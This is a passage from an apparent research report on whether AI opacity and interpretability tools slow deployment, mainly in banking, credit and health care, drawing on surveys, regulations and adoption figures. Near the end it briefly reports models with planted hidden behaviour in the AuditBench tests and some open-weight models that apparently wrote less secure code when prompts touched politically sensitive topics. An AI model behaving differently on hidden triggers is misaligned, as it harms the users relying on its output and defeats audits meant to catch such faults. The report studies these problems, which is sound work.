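| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 81% |
| Lack of talent and skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 81% |
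| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 79% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 62% |

These answers are some of the best support for the claim that opacity makes gatekeepers hesitate. Nearly four in five firms said the need for transparency and explainability constrained them at least somewhat, more than said the same of data protection rules. But only 16% called it a large constraint. For most of these firms, the need for explainability made a project harder but didn't stop it.

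Of the firms that used AI, 81% already used at least one explanation method, most often a ranking of inputs by importance (72%) or SHAP (64%). Evidently, firms often use explanation tools while only partly understanding their models. The tools may have helped firms deploy models they did not fully understand, or firms may have adopted the tools because they were uneasy about models already in use. A survey taken at a single point in time can't show which.

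The Bank and the FCA repeated the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). This time 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). When asked what limited their use of AI from outside suppliers, 40% cited information security and operational resilience, and 34% cited limited transparency into the suppliers' systems. The 34% does not mean that worry about opacity had halved since 2024, because the earlier question was about AI in general and let firms report even a small constraint.

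In 2024, outside suppliers provided 35% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important to their business, and by 2026 that share had risen to 53%. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

Those last two figures bear more directly on the worry about false reassurance than anything in the Eurostat or Census results. Most of these firms relied on a supplier's assurances instead of understanding the system themselves. The figures don't show what the assurances contained. Some suppliers may have provided white-box findings, but others may have offered only a security certificate or a contract clause. It is also unclear whether any firm would have refused the system without these assurances.

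Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. These figures are self-reported, and firms that answer a regulator's long questionnaire may be better organized than those that don't.

### Regulators and risk officers

Regulators worry more about AI's opacity than firms do. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 628 organizations, including banks, financial technology firms, AI vendors and 130 regulators. Of the regulators, 56% named opacity and lack of explainability as a top risk, behind data privacy (80%), unreliable outputs (70%) and two kinds of cyber risk. Financial firms' leading worries were privacy, unreliable outputs and loss of human oversight.

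The groups also disagreed about who should be responsible for a failure. The most common view among regulators, held by 38%, was that the financial firm using the AI is mainly responsible. Only 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors agreed. A bank that expects to share the blame with its supplier has less reason to insist on understanding the product.

Respondents overall most often named the availability and quality of data as an obstacle to adoption. Regulators were an exception, citing a lack of AI training (48%) and of talent (47%) slightly more often than data (46%). Vendors cited data most often, at 66%, compared with 40% of financial firms. Vendors may see the problem more clearly because they work with many clients, but they also have an interest in blaming their customers' data.

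In late 2025 the Bank of England held three private discussions with banks and insurers about what slows their adoption of AI. According to the published summary (Bank of England, 2026), participants said that second-line risk teams, which check the risks other departments take, were cautious about AI and could delay its deployment. They attributed this caution partly to a shortage of AI skills and partly to a wish to prove thoroughly that the firm was meeting its supervisor's expectations. They disagreed about whether the teams were too cautious.

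Here, risk teams delay approval partly because the models are opaque. These teams have traditionally approved a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, but participants said this no longer works well as models become more complex.

Several of the firms, however, wanted risk teams to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do, rather than on better interpretability. If supervisors accept this, banks will be able to deploy opaque models sooner without explaining them. Interpretability would then have done nothing to speed deployment, because the firms would have removed the demand for it. Banks have an interest in easier approval, but their argument also has technical merit, since the most successful tools in the AuditBench tests did not look inside the model.

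### Workers and the public

Many people start using AI without waiting for approval. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, but workers in 23% of firms used it for their tasks. Some of those workers were in firms that had not formally adopted AI. Any worries their managers had about opacity would have made no difference to that use.

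The public has taken up AI in much the same way. According to the AI Council at BCCI, about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used a generative AI tool in the three months before Eurostat's 2025 survey. In Bulgaria the figure was 22.5%, although only 8.6% of Bulgarian firms with ten or more employees used AI. Half of Bulgarians aged 16 to 24 used generative AI tools, compared with 8% of those aged 55 to 74.

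This evidence counts against the idea that ordinary users need to understand a system before they will try it. The experiments by Tully and colleagues also count against it, since the people who knew least about AI were the most willing to use it. None of this proves that people trust AI, because someone can use a chatbot every day and doubt much of what it writes, particularly when a mistake wastes only a minute.

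Public distrust can affect deployment even when people can't opt out. A mortgage applicant usually has no say in whether the bank uses a model, and may not know that it does. But applicants can complain, go to another lender or vote for stricter rules. An explanation that satisfied them could therefore help a bank keep a model in use, much as explanations made the food delivery workers more accepting.

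### Why stated worries rarely stop adoption

Naming a risk in a survey is easy, even for a firm that would lose a great deal by giving up a useful system. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms, respondents expected the average benefit of AI to rise by 21% over three years and the average risk by 9%. A manager with those expectations can sincerely worry about opacity and still deploy the system.

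The people at a company who worry about AI may also not be the ones who decide whether to deploy it. A risk officer might answer one survey and a head of sales another, and both answers would count as the company's view. Neither would show whose view prevailed within the company.

Firms also seem to act on their worries by restricting what AI may do, so asking only whether they use it misses the effect. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs still don't let AI make trading decisions by itself.

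Opacity is only one possible reason for these limits. An agent that can move money may also make expensive errors, be hacked or react to other trading programs in ways that make markets less stable. A perfect explanation of its reasoning would not remove all of those dangers. But the limits show that the industry hesitates to use AI where mistakes are costly, even though it has adopted AI almost everywhere else.

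Eurostat's question about non-users cannot detect this kind of hesitation, because a bank that lets AI summarize documents but not approve loans counts as a user. Measuring it would require asking firms about particular projects they had delayed, restricted or rejected, and about the evidence that later changed their minds.

If interpretability increases deployment, much of the increase is likely to come from existing users giving AI more responsibility. A bank that has used a model to draft loan memos might let it approve the loans after a reassuring explanation. The number of applications would stay the same, but a mistake that a loan officer used to catch would now reach the borrower.

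## Laws and supervisory rules that demand explanations

A bank that lets a model refuse mortgages must give rejected applicants a reason. Amodei called this a legal barrier to using AI in mortgage assessment. Whether it is one depends on the kind of explanation the law requires. A rule may require reasons for a single decision, documents on how the developer built and tested the system, or insight into the model's internals. Only the last would legally require interpretability in the strict sense.

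### What an American lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is the main US law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant didn't meet the lender's standards or qualifying score isn't enough.

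Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with credit seems obscure. A lender that relies on a credit report can't simply copy the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

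The standard is otherwise undemanding. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. The commentary doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but it says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

It also describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is acceptable.

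### One refusal worked through

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 1 and the lender requires at least 0.60. The average applicant scores 0.70, and this one scores 0.42. Feature attribution splits the gap as follows:

0.42 = 0.70 − 0.15 (debt) − 0.09 (short credit history) − 0.06 (recent applications for credit) + 0.02 (income)

Income helped the applicant, so it can't be a reason for refusal. The notice could list the other three factors as "amount of debt, length of credit history, number of recent credit applications". Without the numbers, the applicant wouldn't learn that debt mattered as much as the other two reasons combined.

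The reasons also depend on the comparison group. Suppose applicants who barely pass have an average score of 0.62 and tend to have short credit histories themselves. The table compares the two methods, treating the model as a scorecard that adds up points for each factor.

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Credit history | −0.09 | −0.02 |
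| Recent applications | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Income | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Total gap | −0.28 | −0.20 |

In the second column, credit history hardly matters, so the lender could reasonably leave it out of the notice. Two approved methods produce different notices for the same model, applicant and decision.

For a scorecard like this, SHAP attributions measured against the average applicant equal the numbers in the first column. A lender therefore has a good argument that SHAP meets the standard for simple models. The argument is weaker for complex models, where the effect of debt may depend on income and different attribution methods may rank the factors differently. The commentary doesn't define "substantially similar" or mention SHAP, LIME or any other interpretability tool.

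Even an accurate notice doesn't show how often the model is wrong, whether some other input is a proxy for race, or how the applicant could get approved. Cutting the debt to the average would raise the score only to 0.57, which is still a refusal. To be approved, the applicant would also need to bring recent applications down to the average, which would raise the score to 0.63.

### When a language model makes the decision

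A language model that decides credit applications on its own creates a harder problem, because the reasons it gives when asked are not a record of the factors it used. Regulation B doesn't require anyone to approve the model before the lender uses it, but the lender breaks the rules each time it sends out inaccurate reasons. This gives lenders a sound legal reason to hesitate, and the commentary contains no approved method for getting accurate reasons from such a model.

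Lenders can avoid some of the difficulty by limiting what the model does. Approvals don't require reasons, so a lender might let an opaque model approve the strongest applications and pass the rest to a loan officer. But when a scoring system neither approves nor rejects an application and a person then refuses it, the commentary still requires reasons from both stages.

The lender would be safer having the language model extract figures from the documents and letting a conventional scorecard decide. It could then state the scorecard's reasons accurately. But if the language model misread a payslip, the notice would accurately explain a score based on wrong information about the applicant.

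### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB addressed opaque models directly in two circulars. The first, in 2022, stated that a lender can't excuse a violation by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The second, in 2023, warned lenders not to pick a reason from the CFPB's sample forms unless it was the real reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

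The withdrawal notice, which America's Credit Unions quotes in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, says that the Bureau should no longer enforce or rely on the guidance, though the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's (NCLC) *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice doesn't dispute what the guidance said. Another NCLC article (2025) explains how borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

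The law that the circulars interpreted still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, so a model's opacity is no better a defense than it was in 2022. But lenders may now think the Bureau is less likely to act against them, which could make them more willing to use opaque models even if explanations have not improved.

The Bureau amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes three principal changes, in force since July 21, none of which affects the duty to give reasons. One removes the provisions that supported disparate-impact claims, in which a lender is liable for a policy that looks neutral but harms one group more than others. Lenders that feared such claims had reason to search their models for hidden bias, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. Mortgage lenders still have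 some reason to do so, because the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law, in 2015. But Regulation B now puts more weight on explaining individual refusals than on finding faults that affect thousands of applicants, though interpretability could do the most good by finding such faults.

### Model risk guidance for banks

Bank supervisors are more concerned with whether a bank understands and controls its models. From 2011, the main American guidance was SR 11-7, which called for banks to document and validate their models and have independent experts challenge them. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

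The new guidance keeps much of that approach for conventional models. Reviewers examine a model's design, compare its predictions with what happened and monitor it over time. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. This comes close to officially accepting interpretability, but the guidance doesn't specify any measures, and a bank can choose the comparison instead.

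SR 26-2 would do little to stop our bank from using a language model to assess mortgages. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need can start earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

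The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI. If American banks adopt language models faster after these changes, the cause may be looser supervision rather than interpretability.

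### Supervisors in other countries

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, reviews model risk guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Few of the guidance documents mention explainability, but many imply it by stating that directors, validators and users should understand a model. An opaque model in an important use will probably get a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements, so the pressure to explain is greatest for the least explainable models.

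The Emirati central bank has the strictest rule on purchased models. A bank must treat any such model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, the rule would exclude almost every commercial language model. CDBF similarly argues in a Swiss legal commentary that model risk rules in general, if applied strictly, "effectively prohibit" the most advanced AI.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that current tools can satisfy strict rules. SHAP and LIME may misrepresent how a model reached its decision, and a small change in the data may produce a very different explanation. There is no agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct and complete. Language models are even harder to explain because their output can vary when the input doesn't, and banks usually don't know how the supplier trained them.

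Some supervisors are willing to use these tools anyway. Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize, suggests that the use of complex AI could be conditional on tools such as Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) or LIME. The tools would then help determine whether an insurer could deploy a system, which is what critics worry about. But the guidance also notes the tools' limits and advises considering a simpler model when the risks are high or the tools are inadequate.

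Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors sometimes waive part of the explainability requirement. A bank could use a complex model that falls slightly short of the requirement if it clearly outperformed simpler models and the bank added safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs. British firms told the Bank of England they wanted a similar approach from their risk teams. The proposal would let banks deploy opaque models based on their test results.

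Opacity is a more serious obstacle when a bank wants to use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that supervisors, who must approve such models, could disallow complex AI for this purpose. However, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. As a compromise, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of lending, or setting a stricter minimum on the results so that a faulty model can't reduce a bank's capital too far.

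### The European right to an explanation

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

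The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and covers fully automated decisions with significant effects. A company can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. It also can't just hand over a formula or list every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

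A court-appointed expert in Vienna had recommended much fuller disclosure, including the formula, the customer's value on each factor and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check her own against them. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the worked example of a refusal, the lender could write, "You would still have been refused if only your debt had been average, but you would have been approved if your number of recent applications had been average too."

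That statement is more useful to the applicant than the American notice. The lender can produce it by changing the inputs and running the model again, without access to the model's internals. It accurately describes what the model does, but only for the changes the lender tried.

The ruling gives people a right to an explanation after a decision, but it doesn't require lenders to get a model approved first. The GDPR does restrict fully automated decisions to cases where a contract with the person requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Providing explanations doesn't exempt a company from these conditions.

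### The AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the companies using it to interpret its output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where relevant, ability to explain its output. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the company using the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires anyone to explain the model's internal computations.

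Article 13 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties for stand-alone systems, which include credit assessment, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review notes. This was partly because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. Some countries also hadn't appointed supervisory authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Developers who want to use interpretability methods to satisfy Article 13 therefore can't yet rely on finished standards.

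Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it applies from August 2, 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113* of the amended Act. Its practical effect is uncertain because it covers high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

The transition rules also give developers a reason to launch early. A high-risk system already in use when the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A future duty to explain could therefore speed up the deployment of a credit model that is hard to explain, because its developer could avoid the duty by launching before that date.

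Once Article 13 applies, it can keep a high-risk system off the market, because developers must confirm that the system meets the requirements before they sell it. For credit assessment, the developer normally carries out this check itself, even though it has an interest in making the sale.

### Medical devices

Medical devices face stricter checks before sale. In the United States, makers of most moderate- and high-risk devices, including AI software, need authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective, but no general rule requires them to explain how a model works internally.

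An explanation can, however, help software avoid this review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. Explanations can therefore get software to market faster, on the assumption that clinicians will use them to catch mistakes. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that assumption, although its biased model read X-rays and so would not have been exempt.

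The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for AI built into medical devices begin on August 2, 2028. Until then, developers must follow the existing device rules.

### Which rules can stop a deployment

The table separates rules that can block a system from rules that add work or legal risk.

| Rule | What it requires or recommends | Accepted interpretability method | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
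| Regulation B | Reasons for one refusal | None by name | Legal risk if the reasons are wrong |
| SR 26-2 | Documentation and validation | "Interpretability measures", none specified | Extra work, not enforceable |
| Capital model rules | Documentation and a sound, well-understood design | No agreed method | Can block a model for this use |
| Insurance supervisors' guidance | Explanations of outcomes | Shapley values and LIME suggested | Can block if a supervisor adopts it as a condition |
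| GDPR | Explanation of one decision | Effect of changed data may be enough | Extra work after a decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation and interpretable output | None yet | Can block from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of one decision | None by name | Extra work after a decision |
| Cures Act exemption | Basis for a recommendation | None by name | Can remove the need for FDA review |

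None of these rules requires the kind of insight that probes or sparse autoencoders offer. A bank could know a lot about its model's activations and still have to work out which reasons to list on a refusal notice.

Amodei's mortgage example is therefore right about language models that refuse applicants. A lender that uses one this way must report the model's actual reasons, and it has no dependable way to find them. Interpretability that could reliably find those reasons would remove a legal obstacle. But the law already allows other uses of AI in mortgage assessment. Lenders can explain simple scoring models well enough to comply, and they can use language models for much of the work surrounding the decision.

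The larger risk is that a lender will choose the cheapest tool that produces plausible reasons. Applicants can't check whether those reasons match what the model computed, and regulators don't routinely check them before the lender sends them. If a lender uses feature attribution only to fill in notices, it doesn't fix any faults in the model, so any extra deployment adds harm under the break-even formula. The notices could still help applicants correct some errors in the data. For example, an applicant who learns that "recent applications" counted against her may be able to show that two of them were not hers.

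## How opaque systems have spread in practice

If opacity slows AI adoption, opaque systems should have spread slowly, and most slowly in industries where supervisors and customers can demand explanations. Figures on who uses AI and for what allow a rough test of this.

### Chatbots with a billion users

ChatGPT and Gemini have spread widely even though nobody, including their developers, can fully explain how the models produce their answers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, CTV News reports, and 1.2 billion by the end of September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report. Google reported 950 million monthly users of its Gemini app in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and its parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that the app had passed a billion.

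The counts may be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own research, people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. But even if a third of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 800 million people would still use ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI took longer than it had expected to reach a billion users, and CTV News cites news reports that mention growing competition. The competing chatbots are just as opaque, so people who chose them were not waiting for an explainable model.

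The growth shows that most people will use an AI without understanding it, but it is weak evidence about gatekeepers with more at stake. Someone who tries a chatbot decides only for themselves, can stop at any time and usually pays nothing. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had just over 50 million subscribers when it had 900 million weekly users.

### Finance compared with other industries

Finance is a harder test, because lenders must give reasons for refusing credit and supervisors expect banks to understand their models. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms were using AI in early May 2026. The rate was 19.8% across all firms, 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% among retailers, which rarely have to explain their models.

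Banks and insurers would probably have adopted AI faster than shops regardless of the rules, because so much of their work involves documents and predictions. The same gap appears in Luxembourg. Almost 40% of finance and insurance firms there use AI, according to LISER's *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg* (2026), which points to the importance of prediction tasks such as risk assessment.

Professional services, such as law, accounting and engineering, make a fairer comparison. These firms also sell analysis, but they seldom need a supervisor's approval for a model. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives Census figures for both sectors before and after a change in the survey. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function. The figures in the first column below are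 approximate because they are calculated from the growth rates Allen reports.

| Sector | AI used in producing goods or services, autumn 2025 | AI used in any business function, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 23% | 33% |
| Finance | 17% | 30% |
| Manufacturing | 5% | 12% |
| All firms | 10% | 18% |

Finance's rate of AI use is nearly as high as that of professional services on the broad question, but only about three-quarters as high on the narrow one. The narrow question comes closer to the uses that need explaining, because a bank's services are things like loans and payments. One would expect this pattern if financial firms adopted AI freely for office work and more cautiously in their core business.

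But a more mundane explanation is that a law firm's product is largely text. A lawyer who drafts a contract with a chatbot is therefore using AI to produce a service, while a banker who drafts an email with the same chatbot is not.

Despite whatever was slowing it, AI use in finance more than doubled in the year to September 2025 on the narrow survey question, while use among all firms rose by 68%. Feature attribution probably did not cause such a sudden rise, because it was already widely used by then, at least among British financial firms. TechInformed reports that by the second quarter of 2026, AI use in finance had grown more than firms had forecast at the end of 2025. Unexpected trouble with explanations would have pushed growth below the forecast. The evidence for continued growth is mixed, however, since the Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in the sector between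 December and early May.

### Office work and decisions

Most AI use is very different from deciding whether to refuse a loan. Among American firms that use AI, the most common purposes are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Workers mostly use generative AI for writing or editing (85%), looking things up (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). Two-thirds of the firms use AI only to help people with tasks, not to take them over. These figures cover all sectors, and only about one business in ten answered the survey, according to a summary of the paper.

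Much of the use is also infrequent. Allen cites a November 2025 survey of individuals in which 63% of finance workers used generative AI at work, compared with 41% of the whole workforce. Only 12% of the workforce used it daily.

Opacity matters little in this kind of work because a person can judge the result directly. A marketing manager who reads a draft before sending it can see whether it is good, and an account of the model's activations would add nothing. A mortgage lender can't check a model's decision this way, since it may not find out for years whether the model was right.

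A single adoption rate combines different uses of AI, so a third of finance firms can be using AI while hardly any let a language model reject applicants.

### Machine learning in credit decisions

In credit underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms, the law requires lenders to give reasons. Lenders mostly use programs smaller than language models, such as large collections of decision trees, that learn from past loans which applicants are likely to default.

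American financial institutions started using machine learning to detect fraud several decades ago. They were slower, especially the banks, to use it in underwriting for both regulatory and technical reasons, according to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests new technology in finance, developed the framework in discussions with banks.

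Banks adopted opaque models early for fraud detection and late for lending. This contrast is more informative than a comparison between sectors because both uses are in the same industry. Banks have to give reasons when they refuse a loan, whereas they usually don't give any when they block a card payment. However, they also learn fairly quickly whether a payment was fraudulent, so they can trust a fraud model on its record. They learn more slowly whether a loan will be repaid, which would have made them cautious about lending models even without the duty to explain.

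An early market survey by FinRegLab found banks and other lenders already using machine learning in underwriting, with many more looking closely at it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that machine-learning models were by then deciding applications from hundreds of thousands of people and small businesses every week. Most of the adoption was at large banks and nonbank financial technology firms.

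Explanation tools were part of this change. Some companies first tried building a simpler model to imitate the complex one and using it to find the reasons for a refusal. Practitioners now widely accept that this method is too inaccurate for refusal notices, and lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values. They choose a method and a comparison group while developing the model, generate sample notices, and have compliance or legal staff review the results before launch, so the explanations can influence whether a model goes into use.

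The reassurance that explanation tools give lenders is partly justified. FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested such tools by changing the inputs that a tool had named as important and measuring how much the applicant's score moved. Only some tools reliably found the inputs that mattered. A lender that chose its tool carefully had good grounds to believe the reasons it gave applicants, but a lender with an unreliable tool could have been just as confident.

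Reliable explanations did little to make the models fairer. The usual approach was to find the inputs that contributed most to a gap between demographic groups, then remove or adjust them. Automated methods that generated many alternative models produced options that were more accurate and had smaller gaps. In terms of the break-even formula, the explanations may have helped lenders deploy more models, but they were less effective than another technique at removing this kind of fault.

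Attribution and machine-learning lending spread together, but this does not show that attribution led lenders to adopt machine learning. Over the same period, data became cheaper, software improved, and the new models predicted defaults better. VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, reported that machine learning improved accuracy by 16.6% on new bank cards for consumers whose credit files had not been updated in six months. A gain like that gives a lender a strong reason to adopt the model and then look for a way to explain it.

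The difference between banks and other lenders also suggests that the refusal notice was not the main obstacle. Both must send notices, so that rule can't explain why lenders that are not banks are more likely to use models with thousands of inputs. Banks tend to prefer models with fewer inputs, partly because they are easier to interpret, but also because they cost less to maintain and are less likely to fit chance patterns. Stricter supervision of banks probably explains some of the difference. Small banks have also been slow because they lack the staff to oversee the companies that would sell them a model.

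Demands for explanation have more clearly affected which models banks use than whether they use machine learning at all. Many lenders limit how deep decision trees can grow or how inputs can combine, so that staff can follow the result. A better explanation tool could persuade such a lender to accept a more complex model. This effect of interpretability on deployment would not appear in a count of "firms using AI", because the lender would already be included.

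By contrast, FinRegLab reports that banks do not widely use generative AI, such as language models, in underwriting because they are concerned that they can't manage its risks effectively there. This is the clearest sign of a barrier in the adoption record. It is credible because the banks that helped develop the framework have an interest in making AI lending look manageable, yet they still treated generative AI as an exception. Opacity is only part of the problem, however. Language models also make things up, give inconsistent answers and learn from data scraped from the internet, and a bank might reject them for those reasons even if it could explain every output.

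### Health care

Opacity may not explain why few health care firms use AI. In Luxembourg, fewer than 10% of them do, compared with almost 40% of finance firms. But the rate is also below 10% in construction and real estate, where few people ask for explanations.

Industry figures are a poor measure of AI use in medical imaging. Allen notes that American statistics classify drug companies as manufacturing and life-science research firms as professional services, so the health sector excludes some likely heavy users of AI. The sector does include nursing homes and day-care centers, which do not interpret medical scans.

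The FDA doesn't generally require explanations, so any hesitation over opaque imaging software is more likely to come from the hospitals that buy it or the radiologists who use it.

The number of authorized devices that display heat maps would not show whether explanations overcome that hesitation. Makers might add heat maps because hospitals insist on them, or because they are easy to produce and look good in a demonstration. A better study would compare similar devices with and without explanations, and record which ones hospitals bought and how often radiologists followed them. It would also need to count mistakes, because the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives little reason to think that heat maps would help radiologists catch them.

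### Why companies chose Chinese models

Some recent purchases show what buyers consider when they don't have to explain anything. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines.

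The chairmen found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The top American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models.

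IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how three companies used them:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one would take up to six months.
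- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an outside developer identified the original.

Anyone with an open-weight model can run probes, steering and every other white-box method on it, which customers of closed models usually can't do. Yet the chairmen list price, flexibility and performance as the drivers of adoption, and don't mention the ability to inspect a model. Cursor's customers adopted its product without knowing whose model was inside it, let alone how that model worked.

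The companies may not have been careless. Airbnb uses American servers, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, and the committees obtained records of the companies' internal evaluations. Restricting where a model runs is another way to manage a system that nobody fully understands, and it doesn't require explaining the model.

Such precautions don't protect against a fault in the model itself. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and Bot Mutiny reports that researchers found some of these models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. AuditBench plants this kind of hidden behavior in its test models. A company could avoid the harm by finding the behavior early, but having the weights doesn't help unless the company looks for it.

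The case is limited as evidence because the chairmen wanted to restrict Chinese models and picked the three companies as illustrations. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the security analyst Mark Montgomery says that companies will always ignore safety to save money up front, but three examples can't prove that. Individual losses are also smaller in customer support and coding than in lending. A company might let an unexplained model answer a guest's question about check-in times but refuse to let it set prices or reject tenants.

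### Deployments that never happened

Adoption records count the systems that firms use, but projects that risk teams reject leave no public record. Suppose 34% of finance firms use AI, and 40% would if opacity worried nobody. Opacity would then have deterred about one potential user in seven. The published rate would also be 34% if opacity had deterred no one and the other 66% of firms had no use for AI.

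There is also no comparison group. Better models, lower prices and, more recently, lighter supervision reached every bank at about the same time, so no statistic can isolate the effect of explanations. Banks could provide better evidence by adding to the model inventories that many already keep. If they also recorded the proposals they rejected, their reasons, and any later reversals, researchers could see how often banks approved a stalled project because of an explanation.

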